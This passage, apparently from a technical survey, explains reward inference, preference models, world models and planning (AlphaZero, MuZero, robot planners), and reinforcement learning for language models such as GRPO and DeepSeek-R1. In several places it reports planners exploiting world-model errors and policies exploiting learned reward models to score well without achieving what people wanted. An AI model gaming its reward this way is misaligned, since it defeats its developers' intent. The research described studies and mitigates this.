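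Rolland and colleagues also found that no number of experts is enough to identify the reward when part of the state, like the weather, changes independently of everything else. A driver who enjoys sunny days gets that enjoyment on either road, so it never affects which one they take. For the same reason, a planner choosing roads doesn't need to know about it. More generally, they prove that data from two environments can be enough to act optimally in a third, even if the reward remains uncertain.

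### Separating goals from mistakes

So far the expert has been optimal, or has made random errors of a known kind. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, meaning whatever process turns the reward into behaviour. At least three such pairs fit a driver who always takes the quicker road:

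- The driver wants short trips and chooses well.
- The driver wants long trips and always makes the worst possible choice.
- The driver has no preference and follows a fixed rule that happens to pick the quicker road.

Watching the driver on other maps won't distinguish the first two explanations, because both predict the same turn on every map. But they have opposite implications for someone who wants to help the driver. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of a description, and the explanation with no preferences is about as short as possible. They argue, but don't prove, that a realistic account of a person would be longer because it has to specify many particular biases.

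A poker example shows that an observer can confuse goals and beliefs even when the person choosing is rational. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens, and she calls his bet. Two opposite goals could explain the call. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that Bob is unlikely to have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think from his confident play that he does have them.

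If Alice said what she thought Bob held, or played a hand in which she knew his cards, her choice would reveal her goal. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this but note that such reasoning assumes she acts sensibly on her beliefs. Observations alone can't justify that assumption. People often agree about each other's goals, which suggests that they share such assumptions, and a program could use the same ones.

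Real mistakes are often systematic, but models of noisy rationality allow only for random ones. Suppose a driver doesn't know that a new road has cut a trip from 30 minutes to 10, and keeps using the old one. A learner compares two hypotheses, that each minute of travel is worth −0.1 to the driver or that it is worth +0.1. Each slow trip multiplies the odds in favour of the second by e², or about 7.4. Even if the learner starts with odds of 1,000 to one against it, five slow trips bring them to about 22 to one in favour. A learner that allowed for the driver's ignorance, or asked about it, could avoid this error.

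Some methods infer particular biases together with a person's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues that does this for short-sighted planning and for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. These methods can correct for the biases they include, but a bias the designer left out will still look like a preference.

### Choices between two answers

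Another way to learn a reward is to ask people to compare two options. Developers of language models use this method widely, showing an annotator two answers, a and b, to the same prompt x and recording which one the annotator prefers. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of that choice:

P(a preferred to b) = exp(s(x, a)) / (exp(s(x, a)) + exp(s(x, b)))

This is conditional logit with two options. A neural network called a reward model computes the score s, and training minimises the log loss on the annotators' choices. The label is still a recorded choice, but the data now include the rejected alternative. The predicted probability of each choice depends only on the difference between the two scores. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of being chosen, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%.

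The formula assumes that all annotators share one set of scores and that their errors follow the same pattern for every pair. If a beats b 73% of the time and b beats c 73% of the time, the formula implies that a beats c 88% of the time, but real preferences don't have to follow this rule. The formula also can't distinguish disagreement from indifference. If half of the annotators strongly prefer short answers and half strongly prefer long ones, the two kinds of answer get equal scores, as they would if nobody cared about length. A choice may reflect a false belief, as with the poker player. For example, an annotator may prefer a confident answer without noticing that it is wrong.

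### Learning a reward from example answers

Inverse reinforcement learning can also produce a reward for a language model without comparisons by annotators. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal published one such method, PARED, in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (July 2026). They took 2,000 prompts from a public Anthropic dataset and had GPT-5.1 answer each one twice, once for an adult and once for a child. These 4,000 answers were the demonstrations.

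PARED describes every answer by eight numbers: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, the proportions of five topics, and the length. For each audience, a simple classifier learns to distinguish the demonstrations from the trained model's answers. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the classifier's probability that it is a demonstration. The researchers then train the model on this reward with reinforcement learning and keep refitting the classifier to the model's latest answers.

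The experiments tested the method on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model. For each audience, another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared the answers Qwen gave to 400 new prompts before and after training. The table shows how often the trained model won, excluding ties. Fine-tuning here means supervised training on the demonstrations, and DPO trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

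| Training | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| PARED only | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuning only | 79.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then the helpfulness and harmlessness scores as the reward | 73.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 82.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% |

PARED alone did worse than supervised learning, but it improved a model that had already learned from the same demonstrations. With only 500 demonstrations, however, PARED alone reached 64.6%, compared with 57.9% for fine-tuning. Maximising the two scores directly made the fine-tuned model worse, which suggests that the demonstrations contained useful information about how to combine the features. This result did not hold for Gemma 3 4B, where maximising the scores directly reached 75.9% after fine-tuning and PARED reached only 61.8%.

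Because the features have names, Wiliński and colleagues could see when the reward went wrong. In one test they stopped refitting the classifier, which had learned to associate length with GPT-5.1. The model's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, and the classifier scored its answers as more typical of GPT-5.1 than GPT-5.1's own, but the win rate was only 58.1%. With refitting, answers stayed at about 648 tokens. Removing length from the features also solved the problem, and refitting then made little difference.

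Wiliński and colleagues describe several related methods. VARL (2026) combines a similar classifier with automatic checks of whether an answer is correct. It also had problems with length when the classifier was given whole stories instead of summaries. RARO (2025) trains a model to reason by having a critic compare its answers with an expert's. EBFT (2026) rewards a model for matching the demonstrations' average features, without a classifier.

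GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations for the main experiments and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote those for a further test, so none came from people, despite the study's title. A single AI model judged the comparisons, and its judgements may have been biased towards a certain style or length. The reward measures how closely the model's answers resemble the demonstrations, so it provides less guidance as the answers become more similar to them. In this respect PARED is closer to GAIL than to methods for recovering an expert's goal, and Wiliński and colleagues describe it as adversarial imitation.

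## Learning a model of consequences and searching it

An agent that knows its goal still needs to know what each action would lead to, and supervised learning can teach it this too. The action becomes part of the input, along with the state, and the labels are the next state and the reward. The learner then predicts the results of an action instead of whether an expert would take it.

Suppose a new driver takes the right-hand road to A and arrives in 30 minutes. A policy cloned from this trip learns a bad turn, but a model that predicts travel times gets a correct and useful example of how long that road takes. If the company later decides to minimise tolls instead of time, the recorded turns are out of date but the travel times are still correct. However, the log must include trips on both roads, and the predictor's inputs must include anything that influenced both the driver's choice and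 the travel time.

Such a predictor is called a world model. In reinforcement learning, the term usually means a learned approximation of the transition probabilities P(s′|s, a), and often of the rewards. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term "surprisingly ambiguous" because people also use it for video generators and simulators.

### The planning loop

*SAFER* (2026), a paper on autonomous driving, distinguishes two uses of a world model. A learner can train a policy on imagined episodes, or it can search for good actions while it operates. The second approach works as follows:

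1. Fit the model to recorded states, actions and results.
2. Propose several sequences of actions from the current state.
3. Predict where each sequence leads, using each predicted state as the input for the next step.
4. Score the predicted outcomes against the goal.
5. Carry out the first part of the best sequence.
6. Observe what happened, and plan again from there.

Errors in step 3 accumulate over a long sequence, much as a cloned policy's errors do, but each new observation gives the planner a correct starting point. The observations can also serve as training data for the next fit.

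*IMWM* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a common search procedure called the cross-entropy method. For each decision, the planner draws 300 random action sequences and keeps the 30 with the best predicted outcomes. It then draws 300 more from a distribution fitted to those 30, and repeats the process. After 30 rounds and 9,000 predictions, it carries out the average of the last 30 sequences it kept.

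### AlphaZero: search as the teacher

In chess, the rules already give the exact result of every move, so a program can search without learning a world model. The difficulty is that there are far too many continuations to examine. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, uses a neural network to decide which ones are worth examining. For a board position s, the network gives a probability p(a) for each move and a value v, its estimate of the game's result. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how it learns:

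1. The program starts with random network weights and plays against itself.
2. Before each move, it simulates many continuations. The simulations favour moves with a high probability, a high average value so far and few previous visits.
3. The search produces new move probabilities π, based on how often the simulations chose each move, and the program picks its move from these.
4. At the end of the game, the program records the result z as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss.
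5. The network trains to predict π and z for the positions in the game, and the updated network guides the next games.

The training loss for one position is

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the value, and the second is log loss with the search's probabilities as the label. The third term penalises large network weights θ.

Suppose the network gives a queen sacrifice a probability of 0.1, but the search finds that it usually wins and spends 60% of its simulations on it. The label for that move is then 0.6. After training on this label, the network suggests the sacrifice earlier in similar positions, so the next search has more time to look further ahead. AlphaZero's labels come from its own network combined with search, so they improve as the network does, unlike the labels a fixed expert supplies in behaviour cloning.

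AlphaZero surpassed the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, using 5,000 specialised processors to generate games and 64 to train the network. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games and drew the other 72. It examined 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

### MuZero: learning only what planning needs

A robot or a video-game player has no rule book to search with. One option is to predict every future image in full, but most of the detail in an image has no bearing on which action is better. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced MuZero, which avoids this by learning three connected functions:

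- a representation function that turns past observations into a hidden state;
- a dynamics function that takes a hidden state and an action and gives a reward and the next hidden state;
- a prediction function that gives move probabilities and a value for a hidden state.

In training, the model starts from a recorded position and follows the next five recorded actions. At each step it predicts three labels: the reward received, the move probabilities found by search, and the eventual result or an estimate of it. It doesn't have to reconstruct the board or the screen, so its hidden states need not resemble the real ones. The search then works on hidden states just as AlphaZero's search works on board positions.

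Without being given the rules, MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's. The best earlier method, R2D2, used no world model and scored 1,921%. When the researchers replaced MuZero's training objective with Q-learning and removed the search, the program learned Ms. Pac-Man more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

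MuZero's model is specific to its goal, however. A hidden state that predicts the score in one game can omit anything that doesn't affect that score, even if a different goal would depend on it. A model that predicts complete future states must also predict details irrelevant to the current goal, but it can be used with a new reward.

Search also helped less in Atari than in Go. In Go, MuZero performed as well with its learned model as AlphaZero did with a perfect one, even when it searched for ten seconds per move, about 100 times as long as in training. In Atari, more search improved play only slightly and stopped helping after about 100 simulations, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate. MuZero also played Atari well when it chose moves from its policy network alone, which suggests that the network had learned much of what the search had found.

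### Chess without search

Supervised learning might be able to copy a planner directly if a network can absorb the results of search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (earlier titled *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*). They had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in the positions from 10 million online games. This gave 15.3 billion action values, which would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years to compute.

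A transformer with 270 million parameters learned to predict these values. To play, a program uses the network to predict the value of each legal move and picks the move with the highest value. The network reached a rating of 2,895 against people in fast online games, which is grandmaster level. Nearly every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data, so memorisation can't explain the network's strength.

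The study also compared networks trained on different labels from the same engine. One learned the value of every move, another learned the value of each position, and a third learned only the engine's best move, which is behaviour cloning. The table shows results for smaller networks of 9 million parameters, with ratings relative to the behaviour-cloning network.

| Label | Puzzles solved | Best move found | Rating, same games | Rating, same number of examples |
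|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | 83.3% | 63.0% | +492 | +252 |
| Value of each position | 77.5% | 58.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Best move only | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0 | 0 |

Each position gives about 30 move values but only one best move, so the first network had about 30 times as many examples from the same games. The last column shows the results without this advantage, when all three networks were trained on 40 million examples. Learning move values was then no better than learning position values, but both were still about 250 rating points ahead of cloning. Under the usual rating formula, that lead corresponds to an expected score of about 81%.

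Ruoss and colleagues think this is because a best-move label omits how good the move is and how much worse the others are. When two moves are almost equal, the label marks one as right and the other as wrong, just as it does when the second move loses the queen. They suspect that training on the engine's full distribution over moves would close most of the gap, but they did not test this. The position-value network also benefited somewhat from the rules of chess, because it chose moves by comparing the positions they would lead to.

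Action values did not fully replace search. In a tournament between programs, the large network was rated 2,299, while Stockfish, which supplied its training labels, was rated 2,711. AlphaZero was rated 1,992 when it used only its value network and 2,470 with 400 simulations per move. For Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design, the corresponding ratings were 2,418 and 2,858. Networks without search have kept improving, and *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a newer Leela network plays at grandmaster level using only its move probabilities.

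The network has no plan, so it sometimes failed to finish games it was winning. It gave a checkmate in three moves and one in five the same value, 100%, so it could switch between winning plans without completing either. The researchers had to let Stockfish choose the move in such positions. The network also adapted badly to Chess960, a variant with the same rules but shuffled starting positions, where the smallest version's rating fell from 2,054 to 1,539. This is probably because the shuffled positions differ too much from its training positions.

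### World Action Planner: searching for robot actions

Robots have neither exact rules nor an engine that can label every action. *World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) combines a learned world model, which predicts video, with a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. A computer first calculates the robot's future pose from the planned action and draws it as a skeleton. The world model then predicts how the surrounding objects will respond. Its training labels are the video frames that actually followed.

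The planner repeats these steps until the task is done:

1. The vision-language model proposes a movement, such as moving the gripper to a point above a can.
2. A controller converts this into robot actions, and the world model generates a video of the result.
3. The vision-language model examines the video and corrects the target. If the can would hit the rim of a basket, for example, it raises the gripper.
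4. The program generates several targets close to the corrected one, and the world model predicts the result of each.
5. The vision-language model ranks the predicted results, and the robot carries out the best action.

For delicate movements such as grasping, the system can also use a small cloned policy. In step 4, the world model then predicts what would happen if the policy took over from each target, so the planner can find a starting point from which the policy is likely to succeed.

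Zhang and colleagues tested the system on two familiar tasks in a row, on familiar tasks with the objects moved, and on new tasks without expert demonstrations. These are the average success rates:

| Method | Two tasks in a row | Objects moved | New task | New task, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (imitation) | 9.6% | 1.7% | 10% | 0% |
| Dreamsteer (ranks an imitation policy's proposals) | 20% | 10.7% | 18% | 5% |
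| Vision-language model without predictions | 42% | 37.7% | 40% | 10% |
| World Action Planner | 72% | 82% | 78% | 65% |

The imitation policies often finished the first of two tasks and then stopped, because no demonstration had shown how to get from the end of one task to the start of the other. When objects moved, the policies kept reaching for the objects' old positions. Dreamsteer has a world model too, but it can choose only among actions that an imitation policy proposes, and it did little better.

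The third row is the most useful comparison, since that system used the same vision-language model but carried out the model's proposals without predicting their results. It already did much better than imitation, so the world model accounts for only part of the improvement. Adding predictions and search raised success by a further 30 to 55 percentage points. The real-robot figures come from only two tasks with 20 trials each.

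For the real robot, the researchers adapted the world model using ten failed attempts to put a green can in a basket. A policy cloned from these attempts would have learned to repeat the failures, but the world model learned how the can and the basket behave, so it could predict successful placements that were not in its training data.

### Why a planner can reuse experience across tasks

Zhang and colleagues also prove a theorem about when planning needs less data than imitation. The |C| tasks each have their own reward but share the same |S| states, |A| actions, transition probabilities and horizon H. Each learner gets K episodes in total. The imitator learns from expert actions without rewards. The planner explores without expert actions, estimates the transition probabilities and then plans for whichever task it receives.

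With enough exploration, the planner's regret to the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√K on every task, no matter how many tasks there are. For any imitator, there is a set of tasks on which its average regret is at least on the order of

min(H, H|S||C|/K)

The term |C| appears because the demonstrations have to be divided among the tasks. In the proof's set of tasks, the right action in each state is independent across tasks, so a demonstration of one task gives no information about the others. By contrast, a measured travel time helps plan every trip that might use that road.

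However, the theorem guarantees an advantage only with a very large number of tasks. To get within ε of the best return, the planner needs at most about H⁵|S|²|A|/ε² episodes and the imitator needs at least about H|S||C|/ε. The planner is therefore certain to need fewer episodes once |C| exceeds about H⁴|S||A|/ε. With 10 steps, 20 states, 5 actions and an ε of 1, this is a million tasks, ignoring constants and logarithms. The planner may need far fewer episodes than its upper bound, so it could have the advantage with far fewer tasks. With few tasks, imitation can be the better choice. Zhang and colleagues argue that robots usually have many possible tasks in a single workspace, but a robot's camera can produce far more than 20 different images, so the threshold is hard to apply to a real robot.

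The other condition is that the planner can calculate the reward for a new task, and its advantage comes from this ability. Knowing the transition probabilities would not help an imitator on the tasks in the proof, and a planner that had to learn each task's reward separately would need as much data as the imitator. Zhang and colleagues state that the theorem does not show planning to be better when both learners have the same information. In their robot system, the vision-language model provides the reward for a new task by judging whether an image shows the task completed.

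A second theorem compares a planner and a policy that both have to work out what a new task requires. It assumes that the transition probabilities and rewards are simple functions of known features. The planner can learn these functions and use them to compare actions when the task arrives. The policy has to represent the result of that comparison directly, and the result can be much more complicated than the functions. In one example, the best action switches 2|A| times as a feature of the task changes. A policy that scores actions with a polynomial of degree below |A| can't switch that often, however much data it has. The theorem does not rule out more flexible policies.

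### When search exploits the model's errors

A planner looks for the action with the best predicted result, which may be one the model overestimates. Suppose 100 routes are equally fast, and the model's error for each is random with a standard deviation of one minute. The route with the shortest predicted time will seem about 2.5 minutes faster than it is. With 10,000 routes the error is about 3.9 minutes, so a wider search makes the prediction for the chosen route less reliable.

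*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) tested for this problem in published world models. It counted cases where an early round of the search found a plan that worked, but further optimisation replaced it with one that scored better under the model and failed. The world models could not detect that these plans were faulty, and restricting actions to the permitted range removed only some of them.

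The size of an error matters less than whether it changes the choice. In the earlier example of the icy road, holding straight was worth 1.5 and steering left was worth 1.9 minus the probability of a skid. If the true probability is 0.5, holding straight is better. A model's estimate of 0.7 still leads to holding straight, but an estimate of 0.3 leads to steering left, although both are wrong by 0.2.

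*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes this idea precise by defining a model as exploitable if it ranks some policy above another when the reverse is true in reality. The paper proves that if the planner can choose from all policies, including ones that change over time, a model too crude to separate some policies must also rank some pair the wrong way round, unless it rates every policy the same. One reversed pair is enough to make a model exploitable, even if a planner would choose neither policy, so the result is weaker than it may seem. The paper also gives a looser definition, with a tolerance ε, and calculates how far ahead a planner can safely look under it.

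*SAFER* describes several standard precautions. A planner can compare the predictions of several models, make only short predictions from real states, or subtract a penalty from the reward when the model is uncertain. These precautions keep the planner close to its data, so it may miss better actions elsewhere. Another remedy is to keep fitting the model to the states the planner reaches, much as DAgger collects expert labels in the states a policy reaches. If the model wrongly predicts nine minutes on an untried road, the planner takes the road, and refitting the model on the logged trip soon corrects the prediction. But if the wrong prediction is 40 minutes, the planner avoids the road and collects no data that would correct the error, unless it sometimes explores.

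### The cost of search and the need for a goal

Even a perfect model is not enough if the search never tries a good action. Gao and colleagues showed this by replacing a learned world model with the true simulator, without allowing more search. On a task that involved pushing a block to a target, success rose only from 66.2% to 76.8%. In 127 of the 139 failed episodes, neither of the two searches the researchers logged included an action sequence that would have reached the goal. On another task, navigating between two rooms, success fell slightly, from 87.7% to 85.5%.

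To fix this, they used demonstrations to guide the search. The planner starts from the recorded actions of the most similar demonstration, and a second network, trained on demonstrations, helps score the candidates. With the original learned model, this raised success to 94.7% and 99.2%. The planner can still reject the imitated actions based on the world model's predictions.

Trying more candidates improves the chosen action slowly. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, part of the gap between the chosen action and the best one shrinks as N^(−1/d), where N is the number of candidates and d is the number of quantities to adjust. If d is 3, halving this part takes eight times as many candidates. Errors in the world model and in the ranking don't shrink as N grows. Each prediction also takes time, and Zhang and colleagues list slow video generation as a limitation. In Ruoss and colleagues' tests,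 the large chess network took 57 milliseconds to choose a move, compared with about 1.5 seconds for the Stockfish setup that had labelled its data.

A world model only predicts outcomes, so a planner also needs a way to rank them. Chess has an exact score, and Gao and colleagues gave their planner a picture of the desired result. World Action Planner uses a vision-language model to evaluate outcomes, and other systems use a reward inferred from people's behaviour. If the score is wrong, a better search will find plans that score well without achieving what people wanted.

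### World models inside policies without a planner

Many policies have no separate world model or search, but they may still contain the information a world model would hold. Richens, Abel and colleagues prove in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that a policy must contain this information if it can reach a wide enough range of goals. Planning finds a policy from a goal and a world model, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a world model. Their method infers the world model from a policy and its goals.

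The idea is to give the agent a choice between two goals and see which it pursues. Suppose a van on the left road has to stop at a raised bridge with probability 0.3. The agent must do one of the following, and its first action shows which it has chosen:

- drive the left road 20 times and stop at the bridge at most k times;
- drive the left road 20 times and stop at the bridge more than k times.

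With k = 5, the first option succeeds with probability 0.42, so the best agent picks the second. With k = 6, the first option succeeds with probability 0.61, so the agent picks the first. An observer can infer the probability of 0.3 from this switch at 6 out of 20, using only the agent's choices. Repeating this for every state and action recovers the whole transition function.

The theorem makes these assumptions:

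- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities don't change.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, and always observes the current state.
- The agent's policy takes a goal as input and makes no random choices.
- For every goal made of up to n steps to achieve in order, including either-or combinations, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

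The error in each recovered probability P is then at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0.5, the limit is about 0.09. An agent that can pursue longer goals must contain a more accurate model, even if it often fails. For example, with the same P but δ = 0.9 and n = 1,001, the limit is about 0.06.

The result requires goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent pursues only goals it can reach with its next action, its policy need not contain any information about the transition probabilities. They tested their method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the recovered model was still accurate on average if the agents did well on most long goals.

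*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose randomly, if δ is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin between the two options would always succeed at least half as often as the best agent, and its choices would reveal nothing. The theorem also holds when the agent can't see the full state, but Cifuentes notes that this version may fail if agents have to reach their goals quickly. Without time pressure, an agent can reach the test goals by moving at random, and needs knowledge of the environment only for the first choice.

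The theorem means that if a policy trained by imitation can reach every goal of this kind, its training must have supplied enough information to work out the transition probabilities. The policy must learn what actions do even if it has no explicit world model. The theorem doesn't apply to narrow policies. A clone that goes left for A and right for B doesn't need to know travel times, and training a chess network only to win doesn't establish that it can pursue other goals.

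The theorem also does not show that a policy uses its information to plan. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a world model. They add that adapting to a changed environment takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. When roadworks slow the left road, an engineer can correct one travel time in an explicit model and run the planner again. The engineer has no single number to correct if that travel time is spread across the weights of a policy network.

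## Training language models on the results of their own actions

A language model starts out as a supervised learner. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token of text that people wrote. Supervised fine-tuning usually comes next, and trains the model on examples of good answers. Both steps are behaviour cloning. Reinforcement learning often follows, in which the model writes its own answers and learns from their scores.

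### Text generation as a decision problem

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) describes writing as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the horizon is the maximum length of the answer. The reward often comes only at the end, for example, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

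When a language model only generates text, the transition probabilities are trivial, because the next state is always the old text with the new token added. If the model can use tools and writes a command for a computer, the next state also includes the computer's response, which the model may not be able to predict.

### The two updates side by side

Training moves a model's weights along a gradient, written ∇, which is the direction that increases some quantity fastest. For a prompt x and an answer y, log π(y|x) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. The two kinds of training follow these directions:

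- supervised fine-tuning: the average of ∇ log π(y|x) over answers y in the data;
- policy gradient: the average of A(y) × ∇ log π(y|x) over answers y that the model itself writes.

A(y) is the advantage, which measures how much better the answer scored than usual. Fine-tuning gives equal weight to answers that someone else wrote. A policy gradient instead trains the model on its own answers, raising the probability of those with a positive advantage and lowering the probability of those with a negative one.

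Swamy and colleagues point out that if every advantage were 1, the policy gradient would leave the model unchanged on average. Training would push up the probability of each answer in proportion to how often the model writes it. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, these pushes would cancel out. A model therefore learns nothing from its own text unless some answers score higher than others. It can learn from text written by people without scores because their answers occur at different frequencies from its own.

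Suppose a model answers the question "What is 17 × 6?" four times and gets it right once. The table shows the weight of each answer under three rules:

| Answer | Weight = reward | Reward minus average | Same, divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 96 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 108 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 112 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

When the weight equals the reward, the update raises the probability of 102 and gives the other answers no weight. A developer who discards the wrong answers and fine-tunes on the rest makes the same update, so fine-tuning on correct samples is a special case of the policy gradient. The two match only while the samples come from the current model. Sampling again after each update preserves the match, much like the repeated retraining that improved play in the three-card game.

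Subtracting the average reward also makes the wrong answers less likely. It doesn't change the expected direction of the update, because weighting every answer by the same constant has no effect on average, but it makes individual updates less noisy. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

### Rewards that a program can check

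In mathematics and programming, a program can often check an answer, so nobody has to write an example solution or compare two attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the AI company DeepSeek, describes a well-known case in which the results of such checks were used as rewards. Its algorithm, GRPO, uses the weights in the last column of the table. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards makes rare successes count for more. With 16 answers, a correct answer has a weight of 3.87 if it is the only one and 1 if eight are correct. GRPO also limits how much an update can change the probabilities and penalises the model for moving far from an earlier version of itself.

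DeepSeek first trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way, directly after pretraining. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program rewarded answers that matched the known solution or contained code that passed tests, and gave a second reward for the correct format. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these questions because the model being trained can learn to exploit their errors during long training. After 10,400 updates, accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The answers also became much longer, with more checking and more alternative approaches, although this stage of training included no examples of either.

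DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the final model, DeepSeek-R1, the company alternated between the two kinds of training:

1. Fine-tune on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. Use reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for staying in one language. This reward slightly reduced performance.
3. Sample answers, filter them and fine-tune on the ones that remain, along with examples of other tasks.
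4. Use reinforcement learning again, adding rewards from models of human preferences.

DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates, to give the policy less time to exploit them.

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same weight, so a useless step in a correct solution becomes more likely along with the useful ones. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that rewarding only the final answer doesn't ensure that the written reasoning affects the answer, or that a reader could work out the answer from that reasoning.

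### On-policy distillation

A teacher model can provide more detailed feedback. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer and the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) defines the reward for a token as

log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token)

with both probabilities based on the text the student has written so far. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.1 and the teacher gives it 0.5, the reward is ln 5, or about 1.61. If the student gave it 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the reward is about −3.91.

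The methods differ as follows:

| Method | Writer of the text | Weight of each token |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | A person or another model | 1 |
| Fine-tuning on correct samples | The model | 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0 |
| GRPO | The model | One number for the whole answer |
| On-policy distillation | The model | Its own number, from the teacher |

Like DAgger, on-policy distillation collects an expert's judgement in the states that the learner reaches, which reduces compounding errors. But the expected reward is highest, at zero, when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so the objective does not reward the student for surpassing its teacher unless the developer adds another reward.

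The method also has a bias, which *Muted Distillation* (2026) describes. It penalises a student for writing what the teacher would not, but not for abandoning some of the teacher's approaches, so a student whose teacher can solve a problem in two ways may learn only one. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a version with several teachers, in which a routing function selects the one that specialises in the subject of the prompt. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) links some failures to vanishing learning signals. Because comparing every possible token takes a lot of computation, it uses only the 16 tokens to which the student assigns the highest probability at each position.

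### What happens when the rules change

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested whether the training method affects how a model handles unfamiliar versions of a task. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on a task with supervised fine-tuning, then continued with either more fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each.

In one task, the model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other, the model followed directions through city streets. It gave its moves as compass directions in training and as "left" or "right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule. These were the results under the new rules:

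| Task | Before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The card figures are the share of games solved, and the navigation figures are the share of correct moves. Reinforcement learning also helped when only the images changed. In a navigation test on routes in new cities, it raised the score from 16.7% to 77.8%, while fine-tuning lowered it to 11.1%.

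Both methods used a single rule in training, so more varied data can't explain the difference. The reward doesn't favour the general solution either, since a model that always counts a king as 10 would earn the full reward in training. One possible reason is that a policy gradient trains the model on answers it already writes, and so disturbs its existing ability to follow instructions less, but this comparison doesn't test that.

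In the card game, the advantage was only a few percentage points and depended on letting the model revise its answers using feedback from a checker. Reinforcement learning improved results under the new rule by 5.99 points with ten checks, but by only 0.48 points with one. Reinforcement learning failed completely without the initial fine-tuning, because the original model's rambling answers contained nothing the checker could score. It also couldn't restore performance under the new rule after too much fine-tuning. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) looks for part of the explanation in the training data and tries to narrow the gap by filtering the examples used for fine-tuning.

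### Why learning a reward first can help

Swamy and colleagues studied a case in which reinforcement learning seems to offer no advantage. A developer has pairs of summaries, with one in each pair labeled as better, and can train the policy directly on them with direct preference optimization (DPO). The developer can also fit a reward model to the same pairs, then use reinforcement learning to train the policy on the model's scores for new summaries the policy writes. The new summaries contain no further information about what people prefer, and the reward model can lose information from the pairs but cannot add any. They prove that both methods produce the same policy if each step finds its exact optimum and the reward models can represent the same set of functions as the policies.

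In practice, the indirect route did better. In the main comparison, both routes used the same human judgements, starting model, training algorithm and number of updates. For the indirect route, the policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt, and the reward model picked the best and worst to form a new pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the policy trained this way had a win rate about 10 to 12 percentage points higher, whether training used all of the human data or only a fraction. Nearly tripling the number of new pairs hardly improved the policy, so the benefit probably doesn't come from having more examples.

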